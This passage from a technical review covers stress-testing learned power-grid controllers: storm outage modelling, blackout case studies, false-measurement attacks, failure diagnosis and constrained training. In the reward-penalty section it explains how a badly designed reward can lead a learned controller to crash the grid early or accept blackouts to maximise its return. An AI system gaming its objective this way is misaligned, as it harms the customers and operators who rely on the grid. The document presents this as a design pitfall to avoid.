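In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini and colleagues model bad weather as the loss of one random line, but real storms can do far more damage. Hurricane Ida took out all eight transmission lines supplying New Orleans in 2021, according to *Scheduling Electricity Production Units to Mitigate Severe Weather Impact* (2026). Portugal's grid operator, REN, reported in *Depression Kristin knocked down 61 Very High Voltage Poles* (2026) that Storm Kristin put ten very-high-voltage lines out of operation in January 2026. Those lines made up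 7 percent of the country's transmission grid and included several critical links between north and south.

Engineers describe how likely equipment is to fail in a storm with a fragility curve. The curve gives the probability of failure at each intensity of the hazard, such as wind speed v. A common form is

P(failure at v) = Φ( ln(v/m) / β )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m is the wind speed at which half of such components fail, and β controls how gradually the risk rises. For illustration, take a pylon with m = 60 metres per second and β = 0.2. Its probability of failure is about 2 percent at 40 metres per second and 18 percent at 50.

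A line fails if any of its pylons fails, so its risk is much higher than a single pylon's. If 20 pylons face winds of 40 metres per second and fail independently at that wind speed, the line fails with probability 1 − (1 − 0.021)²⁰, or about 35 percent. At 50 metres per second, the probability is 98 percent.

A tester can build a storm from these curves as follows:

1. Draw a storm track and work out the wind speed at each line over time.
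2. Read each line's probability of failure from its fragility curve.
3. Draw the failures at random, and time each one for when the wind peaks there.
4. Run the simulation with those outages, using demand and wind generation that match the same storm.

The failures then cluster without any further assumption, because the same wind causes them all. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres per second crosses two lines in one week out of a thousand, and each line has a 35 percent chance of failing during the storm. Both lines fail in about 12 percent of such storms, or roughly one week in 8,000. Multiplying the two lines' separate failure rates would give one week in 8 million, which underestimates the frequency by a factor of a thousand.

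This procedure requires a grid with a realistic map, which abstract test networks may lack. *Recovering Plausible Transmission Outage Scenarios* (2026) cites public models that could help, including a geographically accurate synthetic grid for California.

Testing every combination of line outages soon becomes impractical. The number of ways to lose k lines out of n is n!/(k!(n − k)!). On the 118-substation grid, which has 186 lines, there are 186 single outages, 17,205 pairs and 1,055,240 triples. At one second per test, running all the pairs from a single starting state of the grid would take just under five hours, and running all the triples would take about twelve days. The number of ways to lose ten lines, as Portugal did, is about 10¹⁶.

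Random sampling hardly helps, because few combinations of line outages resemble storm damage. If a storm's path crosses eight lines, only 28 of the grid's 17,205 possible pairs of lines and 56 of its roughly one million triples lie entirely within the path. A randomly drawn triple would fall within it about once in 19,000 draws. But eight lines have only 255 possible combinations of outages, so a tester who starts from the storm's path can try them all.

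Outage records can also guide the choice of test cases. Earlier work cited in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* found that the most frequent multiple-line outages follow recurring patterns.

Lines and plants can fail together even when they are far apart. AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the Australian market operator's report on a statewide blackout, describes two tornadoes that struck at almost the same time about 170 km apart. They damaged three transmission lines, and the resulting faults caused six voltage dips within two minutes. Eight wind farms had a protection setting that allowed only a fixed number of dips in that time. When the setting took effect, these farms and a ninth cut their output by 456 MW in less than seven seconds.

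Imports through the interconnector with neighbouring Victoria then surged to replace the lost power, and the interconnector tripped less than a second later. About 850,000 customers lost electricity. AEMO's modelling indicates that South Australia would have stayed connected if the wind farms had not reduced their output.

These wind farms could fail as a group because they shared a setting in their control software, which a map of storm damage would not have shown. A good list of joint outages should therefore include equipment that shares a pylon, a route, a control setting or a fuel supply.

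The tester also has to decide how much warning to give the controller. An opponent in Grid2Op attacks without warning, but forecasters often predict a storm a day or more ahead. REN credits technical operations and preventive measures in the hours before Storm Kristin with keeping the supply on. Damage to its network caused only local cuts, near one partly destroyed substation. A test without a forecast measures only how the controller reacts. Running the same storm with and without a forecast shows whether the controller can also prepare.

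### Missing and false measurements

A controller relies on measurements of the grid, which can be missing or wrong. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, measured the effect of this by altering the readings that reached a controller while leaving the simulated grid unchanged. The controller was a learned topology agent available as a baseline in Grid2Op, running on the 14-substation grid. The results are averages over 35 scenarios of up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

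One study tested three kinds of perturbation. Random errors imitate faulty sensors. At each step there is a chance, set between 20 and 100 percent, that one more reading of generation, demand or line flow becomes faulty, for half an hour on average. A fifth of the faulty readings drop to zero and the rest are multiplied by a random factor. Gradient-based errors distort the readings by up to 10 percent. A program calculates them at every step to make the controller's preferred action look less attractive. The learned perturbation comes from a second reinforcement learning program, which is trained against the controller and learns when and how to interfere.

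Under random and gradient-based errors, survival and total reward stayed above 90 percent of their level with accurate readings, except when a new random error appeared at every step. Under the learned perturbation, survival, total reward and reward per action all fell below 30 percent.

These percentages are relative to how long the same controller keeps the grid running on accurate readings, not to the full month. At 95 percent, a grid that would have lasted 1,000 steps lasts 950.

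Tjhay and colleagues also counted how often false readings changed the controller's action, and scored how similar each new action was to the original. The score averages two overlaps, one between the substations the two actions affect and one between the individual changes they make. The second overlap gives half credit when both actions move the same connection but to different busbars. If this is the only change in each action, the first overlap is 1, the second is 0.5 and the score is 0.75.

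| Perturbation | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity of the new action | Steps for the grid's state to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% chance per step | 6.1 | 0.005 | 331 |
| Random, 100% chance per step | 33.7 | 0.004 | 304 |
| Gradient-based | 1.7 | 0.240 | 452 |
| Learned | 53.4 | 0.025 | 1,057 |

A similarity of 0.005 means the new action had almost nothing in common with the original. The controller usually survived these mistakes, but its reward per action dropped considerably under random errors because it took more actions to achieve the same result. On a real grid, operators would also have more switching to follow.

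The learned perturbation changed about 1.6 times as many actions as the heaviest random errors did but reduced survival far more, so the number of changed actions doesn't explain the collapse. Its timing and choice of target probably made much of the difference. However, the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the learned program could also blank out readings or replace them with extreme values, which the gradient-based method could not.

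To assess recovery, Tjhay and colleagues measured how far the reward fell below its normal course, how long it took to reach its lowest point and to climb back, and how often this happened. They also tracked how closely the grid's state returned to what it would have been with accurate readings. The grid's state took about a day on average to recover under random errors and nearly four days under the learned perturbation.

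Recovery figures need to be reported with the survival rate, because a collapsed grid has no further drops in reward to count. The learned perturbation did by far the most damage but caused the fewest drops per 1,000 steps, 0.38 compared with 0.62 or more for the others. The figures are also noisy. The total shortfall in reward per 1,000 steps was 47 when the chance of a new random error was 20 percent, 146 at 40 percent and 55 at 60 percent.

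The random errors model a faulty sensor reasonably well but a storm less well, because a storm can cut off a whole substation's data at once. They also leave out the case where a line is reported as in service when it is out. This happened before the Balkan blackout, when a 400 kV line in Bosnia and Herzegovina was out of service to keep the voltage down, but the forecast model exchanged earlier that day listed it as connected. ENTSO-E found that having the line in service would not have changed the outcome much, but a controller that searches by simulation would have been simulating the wrong grid.

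### Turning a blackout report into a scenario

The Balkan report is detailed enough to script a test that combines heat, outages and missing information. The timetable below follows ENTSO-E's account, with a suggested test setting for each stage.

| Time | What happened | Setting in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12:09 | Hot, calm day with several lines out for planned work | Raise demand, lower ratings and start with those lines out |
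| 12:09:16 | First 400 kV line trips | Disconnect it without warning |
| 12:09 to 12:21 | Grid is no longer N-1 secure, but operators cannot see it | Hide data from the neighbouring grid |
| 12:21:30 | Second 400 kV line trips | Disconnect it without warning |
| Next 31.5 seconds | Three more lines trip at about 120 to 130 percent current | Make the relays act within seconds |
| From about 12:23:30 | Voltage collapses | Use a simulator that models voltage |

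Bosnia and Herzegovina lost all of its demand, Albania 97 percent, Montenegro 72 percent and Croatia 26 percent.

The twelve minutes between the first two trips are the most useful for testing a learned controller. A controller that decides every five minutes would have had two or three chances to act. The test should check whether it used them to make the grid N-1 secure again, because the survival rate alone does not reflect this until the second line trips. Operators recalculated N-1 security every 15 minutes, but their calculations did not cover enough of the neighbouring grids, and some operators' lists of possible failures left out the second line. A controller with perfect information about the whole region would have a much easier task than the operators had.

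Grid2Op's default relays would also make the next stage too easy, because they would give the controller about ten minutes that the real dispatchers did not have. A tester can fix this by lowering the instant-trip threshold from 2.0 to about 1.2.

The last stage is harder to reproduce. Automatic transformers kept the voltage up for local customers, but this drew more reactive power from the high-voltage grid and lowered its voltage further. A congestion simulator may show such a collapse only as a power flow with no solution.

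Running the heat without the outages, and the outages on an ordinary day, can also show which of the two the controller can't handle. Testers should put a controller that does nothing and a greedy search through the same scenarios, as in the experiments of van der Sar and colleagues, to show how hard the scenarios are.

A script of this kind is much less suitable for the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, where voltages were too high. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) explains that operators had damped oscillations earlier that day, but their measures also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage. Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and Spain's permitted maximum of 435 kV was close to the level at which generators disconnect.

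A controller trained on *RL2Grid*'s reward would have received a higher reward as the lines became less loaded, because the reward favours spare capacity. A test based on this event has to score voltage directly, include the trip settings of individual generators and simulate events second by second. Changing the inputs to Grid2Op's congestion tasks would not be enough.

### Weather tests of learned controllers so far

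Most published weather tests of learned controllers use distribution networks, the lower-voltage grids that deliver power to customers, or even smaller systems. *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (Jacob, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) is one of the clearer examples. Its controller manages a simulated 123-bus distribution feeder after a storm or attack damages it. The controller opens and closes switches to reroute power, lets some areas run on local generators, and sheds load where necessary.

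Jacob and colleagues simulated clustered outages. For each scenario, their program picks one of 25 centres and a radius of up to a third of the network's width, then randomly disconnects up to about 30 percent of the lines inside that area. They trained on 10,000 of these scenarios and tested on three separate sets of 100. These outages are much closer to storm damage than the loss of one random line, but the program doesn't model wind, and every line within the area is equally likely to fail.

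Researchers compared two versions of the controller, one of which had extra information about the shape of the network around each bus. That version supplied 68 to 73 percent of demand on average, compared with 64 to 69 percent for the other, and earned a higher reward in 82 to 87 percent of scenarios. Results varied widely between scenarios, with a standard deviation of around 30 percentage points in the energy supplied. Both versions are learned, so the comparison doesn't show how well a conventional method would have done.

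The same procedure generated the training and test scenarios, so the results show that the controller can handle new examples of familiar kinds of damage. To test it outside the training distribution, one could disconnect half of the lines in an area or damage two distant areas at once.

Anam, Vu and Zhang (2024), in *Preventive Energy Management for Distribution Systems Under Uncertain Events*, study how to prepare before damage occurs. They give each component a probability of failure, whatever the cause, and train a controller to serve the most important loads while relying less on vulnerable generators. They use conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, to give rare bad outcomes more weight than an ordinary average would.

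With n components there are 2ⁿ combinations of working and failed parts, so Anam and colleagues drop every combination with a probability below 0.0005. This saves a lot of computing but can remove the cases a storm test needs. Their simulated ship has 14 power converters, most with a 5 percent chance of failure. If these fail independently, the cut-off keeps every pair of failures and discards every combination of three or more. The discarded combinations together have only about a 3 percent chance of occurring, but a single cause that hit several converters at once would make them far more likely.

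On both the ship and a 30-bus test grid, a conventional optimiser served slightly more load than the learned controller. The learned controller was faster, taking 1.9 seconds on the 30-bus grid compared with the optimiser's 15.2 seconds. Anam and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still limited in accuracy and scale.

*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (2026) applies several cooperating learned controllers to microgrids, which are small networks that can disconnect from the main grid and run on their own. It considers typhoons in particular.

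Weather tests of learned controllers are much rarer on transmission grids than on distribution feeders. The 2026 study that describes Hurricane Ida covers severe weather on transmission systems, but it uses conventional optimisation to schedule generators. Learned congestion controllers have mainly been tested against the Grid2Op opponents in ordinary weather. Good results on distribution feeders can't substitute for transmission tests, because feeder controllers mostly restore or ration supply within a damaged network, whereas a transmission controller has to stop the first few outages from turning into a cascade.

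## How learned controllers fail and how to find the cause

When a controller fails to prevent a grid collapse in a stress test, the simulator's log usually ends with an error from the power-flow solver. This error is little help in finding the cause, which may have occurred hours earlier.

Learned controllers fail in at least five ways. Training may contain too few rare events to shape the policy. The controller may switch the grid into layouts that did not appear in training, or take an action that helps now but blocks recovery later. Training may also produce a policy that does almost nothing. Finally, in some situations no available action could save the grid. More training might fix the first problem but would not help with the last, so it is useful to find the cause before changing the controller.

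### What 39,635 failures looked like

The main diagnostic study is *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024). It tested three agents on the 118-substation grid from the 2022 competition, using 1,662 week-long scenarios, each run ten times with different random seeds. The first agent did nothing. The second, Senior, used a learned policy to change one substation at a time whenever a line reached 95 percent of its limit. The third, TopoAgent, added a search through 500 complete layouts known to be stable, which it used when the highest line loading was between 85 and 95 percent. Senior and TopoAgent also reconnected lost lines and restored the original layout in calm periods.

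In 16,620 runs each, the do-nothing agent failed 16,474 times, Senior 11,695 times and TopoAgent 11,466 times. For every failure, the researchers compared the grid one step before the collapse with the grid at the start of the scenario. They condensed the 4,295 variables in each observation into 13 figures, such as the number of disconnected lines and the number of substations with a changed layout. Principal component analysis, which merges figures that rise and fall together, reduced these to six. K-means clustering, which puts each failure in the group with the nearest average, then sorted the failures into five clusters.

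| Cluster | Do-nothing | Senior | TopoAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected power lines | 56% | 12% | 12% |
| Decreased load | 26% | 19% | 22% |
| Changed topology | 10% | 61% | 58% |
| Increased power flow on lines | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Increased generator output | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Each cluster is named for what stood out in it, which may not be the cause of the collapse. In the disconnected-lines cluster, an average of 3.9 lines were out just before the collapse, and the highest loading ratio averaged 1.43. In the changed-topology cluster, on average, 5.5 substations differed from the starting layout, but fewer than one line was out and the highest loading ratio was only 1.03. The generator cluster may partly be an artefact, because every scenario starts at night, when some plants produce almost nothing, so their later output looks very large by comparison.

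The solver's error messages did not distinguish the five clusters. In each, roughly three quarters of the failures ended with the network split into pieces, and the rest ended with equations the solver could not solve.

### Whether switching caused the failures

Senior and TopoAgent survived much longer, and a run that avoids an early failure can still fail later for some other reason. The table therefore doesn't show that their own switching caused their failures.

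The results for all runs, including completed ones, support this second explanation. Disconnected-lines failures ended 56 percent of the do-nothing agent's runs but 8 percent of Senior's. The share of runs that lasted the full week rose from 1 to 30 percent, and the share that ended in changed-topology failures rose from 9 to 43 percent. Apparently, Senior prevented most of the early line failures, and many of those runs then failed later in the changed-topology cluster. That cluster had the longest median survival, at 496 steps, or about 41 hours.

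The cluster's defining feature, changed substations, is also hard to avoid for an agent that switches, because it will usually have some whether it is failing or doing well. Lehna and colleagues clustered only the failures, so their results don't show whether changed layouts were more common before a collapse than at other times. Even the do-nothing agent, which never switched anything, has 1,573 failures in this cluster, while 817 of Senior's failures happened with the grid in its original state.

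Other experiments do show that switching can cause harm. *HUGO* (2024), the paper that introduced TopoAgent, compares it with two versions of Senior on 52 validation scenarios. The usual version, which acts at 95 percent loading, scored 37.1 on the competition scale and had a median survival of 988 steps. A version retrained to act at 85 percent switched more, but scored 33.1 and survived 806 steps. TopoAgent also starts acting at 85 percent, but it switches towards layouts known to be stable, which helped it score 41.3 and survive 1,232 steps. Most of the layouts it used most often differed from the original at only one or two substations.

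Van der Sar and colleagues tested a rule that restores the original layout of a 14-substation grid when the grid is calm. A PPO policy trained with the rule completed 88.8 percent of its month-long scenarios. When they removed the rule for the test, a policy of the same design completed 34.0 percent. The rule acts three or four times a month, but without it the grid drifts into layouts that were rare in the policy's training.

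A policy trained without the rule completed 78.6 percent when tested without it. A policy could therefore manage switched layouts if it had learned to operate in them, and the drop in performance came mainly from unfamiliarity. The effect did not appear in policies trained with an opponent and tested without one, which did about equally well with and without the rule.

Both processes most likely contributed to the clusters. A growing number of changed substations over many hours is a sign of harmful drift, especially if restoring them would have saved the grid.

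### Too few rare events to learn from

A policy learns to handle overloads by experiencing them, but as training improves the policy, overloads become rare and it loses most of its chances to learn more. The PPO policy that van der Sar and colleagues trained had an overloaded line in only 0.008 percent of the steps it survived, or less than one five-minute step a month.

Training usually ends a scenario when the grid fails, so states late in a scenario are even rarer in training. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) suggests dividing long scenarios into shorter pieces so that the policy reaches these late states more often. The designers of the 2022 competition trained their baseline agent only on the hardest week of the year, a high-consumption week in February (*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*,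 2022). This trains the agent on more stressed grid states but on no summer conditions.

One possible sign of this problem is that a policy uses few different substation configurations. When an opponent attacked the 14-substation grid, PPO policies trained without attacks used 13 configurations on average. Policies trained with attacks used 91, and greedy search used 88. However, training with attacks raised survival only from 4.7 to 5.7 percent of the month, so unfamiliarity explains little of the sharp drop that attacks cause.

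Learned controllers can also fail in unfamiliar conditions that aren't extreme. When van der Sar and colleagues took a PPO policy trained with a 99 percent threshold for acting and lowered the threshold to 80 percent, its survival rate fell from 97 to 18 percent, slightly worse than doing nothing. The policy trained at 80 percent had a survival rate of 45 percent, so both the unfamiliar states and the extra opportunities for mistakes seem to have contributed to the drop.

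### Line outages absent from training

In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, of the Dutch transmission operator TenneT and Radboud University, tested neural networks on line outages that were not in their training data. They used imitation learning, training the networks to copy the decisions of an expert, here a search program. The training data came from a 14-substation grid, both intact and with one of six lines out. They then tested the networks with two other lines out, one at a time.

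One study compared three designs. The first was a fully connected network, which receives all measurements as one long list. The other two were graph networks, which pass information between pieces of equipment that are connected on the grid. The simpler graph network linked only equipment on the same busbar, so it had no direct information about equipment on the other busbar, even though an action might move something there. The improved version added links between the two busbars and treated each kind of link separately.

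Accuracy in the table is the share of cases where a network chose the expert's action. The last two columns show the share of simulated days that the network completed while an opponent disconnected lines.

| Network | Accuracy, familiar grids | Accuracy, unseen outages | Days completed, familiar outages | Days completed, unseen outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 76.6% | 34.7% | 86.3% | 83.7% |
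| Simple graph | 73.0% | 61.1% | 85.3% | 86.1% |
| Improved graph | 78.5% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Improved graph, trained on the unseen outages | – | 80.7% | – | 92.7% |

With unseen outages, the fully connected network lost more than half of its accuracy, but the share of days it completed fell by only 2.6 percentage points. One reason is that the unseen outages happened to be easier. A controller that took no action completed 54 percent of days with them and 47 percent with familiar outages. Wrong predictions also often do no harm, because several actions may work, and the errors tend to cluster on a few difficult days.

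The last row is therefore the fairest measure of how much unfamiliar outages hurt performance. The improved graph network failed on 12.0 percent of days with unseen outages, compared with 7.3 percent when it had trained on them. The graph design reduced the problem but did not remove it. With greedy search taking over whenever a line exceeded its limit, the three designs completed 93.2 to 94.7 percent of days, so the choice of network mattered less.

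The accuracy figures also support the other explanations of failure. All three networks chose uncommon actions less often than the expert did, as one would expect if rare cases had too little influence on training. Even on familiar grids, the improved graph network's accuracy fell from 95 percent in the original layout to 64 percent when a substation was split between busbars. A controller's predictions are therefore weakest after it has switched the grid out of its original layout, even though its training data included such layouts.

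These results cover two outages on a small grid, and the networks copied an expert instead of learning by trial and error. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) also finds that imitation benefits from allowing several good actions. Its graph network learned from simulations that rated many actions, and it outperformed leading reinforcement learning agents on the 118-substation grid.

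Training with outages has had mixed results on larger grids in research on power-flow prediction, which doesn't involve control. *GENCO* (2026) presents a neural network trained on a 2,000-bus model of Texas with up to two outages and tested with up to 20. Its accuracy declined gradually as outages increased. Its median error was 2.85 times lower than that of a standard linear approximation with one outage and 1.5 times lower with 20. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026), however, randomly removing lines and generators during training made predictions worse on a 500-bus grid that the model had never seen.

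### Actions that block a later recovery

A cooldown can prevent a controller from reversing an earlier action in time to stop a line from tripping. Suppose each changed substation stays locked for 15 minutes, and the controller changes substation A at 12:00 to clear a small overload. At 12:05 a storm trips a line and pushes another to ρ = 1.2. The grid would recover if the controller restored A and then changed substation B, but A is locked until 12:15. By then the ten minutes allowed for an overload have passed, and the line trips before the controller can change B. If the controller had cleared the first overload at another substation, it would only have needed to change B. Under the rules in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023), a line that trips after a moderate overload stays out until the scenario ends, so the delay can leave the grid weaker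 for days.

A policy could learn to avoid this trap only if its training includes enough cases in which a second fault soon follows an action. One-step simulation doesn't reveal the danger, because the grid looks better immediately after the first change. This failure appears in the log as an overload that persists while the substation needed to relieve it is locked. If the grid survives when the run is repeated with the cooldown switched off, the lock probably contributed to the failure.

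There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Van der Sar and colleagues tested a 14-substation grid without cooldowns, so their experiments don't measure it. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) includes cooldowns among the limits that operators must respect, but removing locked equipment from the list of actions only prevents illegal actions. The controller can still use up an option that it will soon need.

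A controller can also reject an action that looks bad now but is necessary for survival. Zetto and colleagues found some evidence of this with their tree search. The search kept the grid running for an average of 4,484 steps when the reward combined costs, overloads, spare capacity and distance from the original layout, compared with 7,937 when it rewarded only survival. They suggest that penalties for small changes in line loading led the search to abandon sequences that would have helped later.

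### Collapse into doing nothing

Doing nothing is a strong strategy on these simulated grids. Fabrizio says the original layout is stable by design and can often last a long time without intervention. According to de Jong and colleagues, controllers trained with reinforcement learning often learn to do nothing because the original layout is usually good enough and better ones are rare.

For example, suppose 3 of 133 actions would each extend survival by 1,000 steps, and the other 130 would each shorten it by 100. An action chosen at random would then shorten survival by an average of (130 × 100 − 3 × 1,000)/133, or about 75 steps. Early in training, the policy therefore learns that acting is worse than waiting, so it acts less often and becomes less likely to find the three good actions.

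A policy can also get stuck in a switched layout. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization* (2023) describes this in the agent that won the first competition of 2020. The agent chose a target layout for the grid, but small changes in the neural network's output often did not change the target. The agent tended to find one effective layout and stay there even when conditions changed.

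The sign of collapse is that a controller leaves the layout unchanged while lines are overloaded, even though a search finds an action that would help. Only actions that change the layout should be counted, since some select the layout already in place. A low count alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020), an agent succeeded in 965 episodes, and in 601 of these it made just two changes that led to the same layout.

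A survival rate close to the do-nothing result doesn't prove collapse either. On ten test scenarios, Fabrizio's complete system survived 6,114 steps on average, but only 785 without its graph network, close to the 647 steps for doing nothing. The weakened version may have been inactive, or its good and bad actions may have cancelled out. Scores below the do-nothing result are easier to interpret. A basic DQN controller tested by Zetto and colleagues lasted 89 steps, compared with 847 for doing nothing, so its actions must have been harmful.

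### Situations that no available action could save

In 4,057 of the 39,635 failures on the 118-substation grid, the line between substations 21 and 22, one of 23 that the opponent can attack, was out of service or about to be. Without it, local demand depends on power from a generator at substation 18, the lines along that route overload, and the grid collapses within three steps. Lehna and colleagues call this a design error in the environment and suggest that Grid2Op may need to allow load shedding.

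The do-nothing agent had 1,367 of these failures, Senior had 1,312 and TopoAgent had 1,378. These similar counts fit the conclusion that skill made no difference after the attack. However, the do-nothing agent's runs were much shorter, so the opponent had less time to attack and one would expect fewer failures. Some of its failures may have been ordinary overloads that tripped the same line, and a better controller might have prevented those.

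If about 8 percent of runs are unwinnable, even a perfect controller can complete only about 92 percent. Unwinnable runs also make scores depend partly on luck, because a controller earns more partial credit the later the fatal attack comes. During training, the policy receives the same penalty in these runs whatever it does, which adds noise without helping it learn the right response.

Leaving out the runs that ended this way would raise Senior's completion rate from 29.6 to 32.2 percent and TopoAgent's from 31.0 to 33.8 percent. This correction is slightly unfair to weak controllers, because their failures before the attack would still count. It would be better to fix the attack times in advance and compare all controllers only up to the fatal attack.

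A controller may also fail because the actions that would save the grid are not on its list. On the 14-substation grid without an opponent, van der Sar and colleagues found that greedy search completed every scenario with a list of 133 actions but only 19 percent with a list of nine. Zetto and colleagues got better results from 203 actions than from a list of 82 chosen for N-1 security. They think the shorter list left out unusual layouts needed in extreme congestion.

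A scenario that one agent always fails may still be possible to complete. The 2020 study with 965 successful episodes also had 35 scenarios that its agent could never complete. De Jong and colleagues later worked on the same kind of grid with the same line limits, and found that a search for N-1-secure layouts completed every day-long scenario without outages. Their scenarios were not necessarily the same, but the result suggests that at least some of the 35 could have been completed. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) reports that even greedy search could hardly cope with the line outages that make this grid almost inoperable.

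### Replaying a failed scenario

The most direct way to find the cause of a failure is to run the same scenario again under different control:

1. Save the demand and generation data, the controller's actions and the time of every outage that the opponent caused. Replay these outages on a fixed schedule. An opponent that targets heavily loaded lines would otherwise attack different lines as soon as the flows changed.
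2. Run the scenario with no action.
3. Run it with exhaustive search, meaning greedy search over every legal action, even if the controller has a shorter list.
4. Run it with perfect foresight, meaning a search that knows all future demand, generation and outages.

Marot and colleagues describe a way to build the search with perfect foresight. The method combines a set of useful actions into possible layouts, then builds a graph of the layouts available over time and the permitted moves between them. The path with the highest total score is the best course of action. With 500 layouts and 2,016 steps, this takes about a million power-flow calculations, or roughly 50 minutes at the speed of the greedy search on the 14-substation grid, and longer on larger grids.

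The results of the three replays narrow down the cause.

| No action | Exhaustive search | Perfect foresight | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | Survives | The controller's own actions caused the failure |
| Fails | Survives | Survives | The controller missed a remedy that was available at the time |
| Fails | Fails | Survives | The grid needed preparation or a sequence of actions |
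| Fails | Fails | Fails | Probably no available action could save the grid |

The replay with perfect foresight is necessary because exhaustive search looks only one step ahead and can make mistakes. In the tests with familiar outages, this greedy search completed 82 percent of days, while the improved graph network of de Jong and colleagues completed 88 percent. Even a failure with perfect foresight does not prove that the case was unwinnable, because the search covers only the layouts on its list.

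Perfect foresight can also replace greedy search as the upper benchmark, so that a controller's score is the fraction of the gap between doing nothing and perfect foresight that it closes. Marot and colleagues normalise scores this way, which accounts for the difficulty of the scenario. Suppose the grid survives for 600 steps when nothing is done and 1,200 with the controller. If it survives all 2,016 steps with perfect foresight, the controller scores 600/1,416, or 0.42. If it fails at step 1,250 even with perfect foresight, the controller scores 600/650, or 0.92, because it had little room to do better.

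The next step is to find the last moment at which the grid could still be saved. The tester restarts the search with perfect foresight from the middle of the controller's run, then moves later if it succeeds and earlier if it fails. Each replay halves the interval, so a week of 2,016 steps takes about 11 replays. This works because a search that can save the grid from noon can also save it from any earlier time by first repeating the controller's actions until noon, provided its list of layouts includes those the controller used.

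A few changes at that point can separate the remaining explanations. If the same controller survives with the original layout restored, drift is the likely cause. If switching off the cooldown saves the grid, the controller had probably blocked its own recovery. If neither helps and the controller leaves an effective action unused, the training records should show whether training included similar outages and how often the controller took that action.

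## Training controllers to respect limits and withstand outages

When replays show that the policy caused a failure and that the grid could have been saved, the designer will usually try to train the policy differently. The designer can penalize dangerous states, impose explicit limits, or add outages to the training scenarios. Each method relies on assumptions about rare events, and these determine how far it can be trusted when one occurs. All the experiments in this section ran in simulation.

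### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method subtracts points from the reward for overloads and blackouts. Su and colleagues find that it often fails to enforce the hard physical limits of a power system.

A controller trained with a penalty for failure can still learn to accept failure if avoiding it would lower the average return. Suppose a certain storm arrives in one week out of 1,000, and an unprepared grid blacks out, with a penalty of 1,000 points. The expected penalty is 1 point a week. If staying prepared requires redispatch that lowers the return by 2 points a week, the policy with the highest average return stays unprepared and accepts the blackout. Preparation would raise the average return only if the penalty were above 2,000 points, and a designer who doesn't know how often the storm occurs can't calculate that threshold.

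*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) warns that mostly negative rewards may also teach an agent to crash the grid early, because a blackout stops the losses. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing 1 point at every step indefinitely adds up to a loss of 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 points. If the penalty for a blackout is 50 points, crashing the grid immediately gives a better return.

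### Limits on the average cost

A constrained Markov decision process keeps costs separate from the reward. Training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ τᵢ for every i

where J(π) is the expected return, Cᵢ(π) is the expected total cost of type i, and τᵢ is the limit on that cost. A cost could be, for example, the number of overloaded lines at each step, added up over the scenario.

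Most learning methods can't handle such limits directly, so designers move them into the objective. This gives the Lagrangian form:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ λᵢ [ Cᵢ(π) − τᵢ ]

Each multiplier λᵢ works as a penalty that training adjusts automatically. After each improvement of the policy, the program updates the multipliers:

λᵢ ← max( 0, λᵢ + η [ Cᵢ(π) − τᵢ ] )

where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds its limit and falls towards zero while the policy stays within it. The designer therefore chooses an acceptable cost and doesn't have to guess the right penalty.

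However, the limit applies to an average. Suppose the limited quantity is 0.5 in ordinary weeks and 100 in one week out of 1,000. Its mean is 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 100, or about 0.6, which is below a limit of 1. The policy would still meet the limit if the quantity reached 500 in the bad week.

Such a week has little effect on the multiplier. If each update uses 100 simulated weeks, about nine batches in ten contain no bad week and have a mean cost of 0.5. A batch with one bad week has a mean cost of 1.495, which raises the multiplier from zero to 0.495η. The next ordinary batch lowers it by 0.5η, back to zero, so the policy is penalized for only one update.

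Some designers use a logarithmic barrier instead of a multiplier. They add a term proportional to log(τ − C) to the objective, and this term falls toward negative infinity as the average cost C approaches the limit τ. The barrier has the same weakness as the multiplier, because an average cost of 0.6 is well below the limit. Su and colleagues say that penalties, Lagrangian methods and barrier functions all encourage a policy to respect limits but cannot guarantee that it will.

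### Giving the worst weeks more weight

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Anam, Vu and Zhang used in their preventive energy controller, is the average cost in the worst share q of cases. A form that suits training is

CVaR(q) = min over z of { z + E[ max(C − z, 0) ] / q }

where C is the cost of a week and the best z is the cost at which the worst share begins. In the example, the worst 1 percent of 1,000 weeks consists of one week that costs 100 and nine that cost 0.5. Their average is (100 + 4.5)/10, or 10.45. The formula gives the same answer with z = 0.5, since 0.5 + (0.001 × 99.5)/0.01 = 10.45. With a limit of 1 on this measure, the policy would fail clearly.

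The result depends heavily on the chosen share.

| Worst share of weeks | Average cost | Within a limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary mean) | 0.60 | Yes |
| 20% | 0.998 | Yes |
| 5% | 2.49 | No |
| 1% | 10.45 | No |
| 0.1% | 100 | No |

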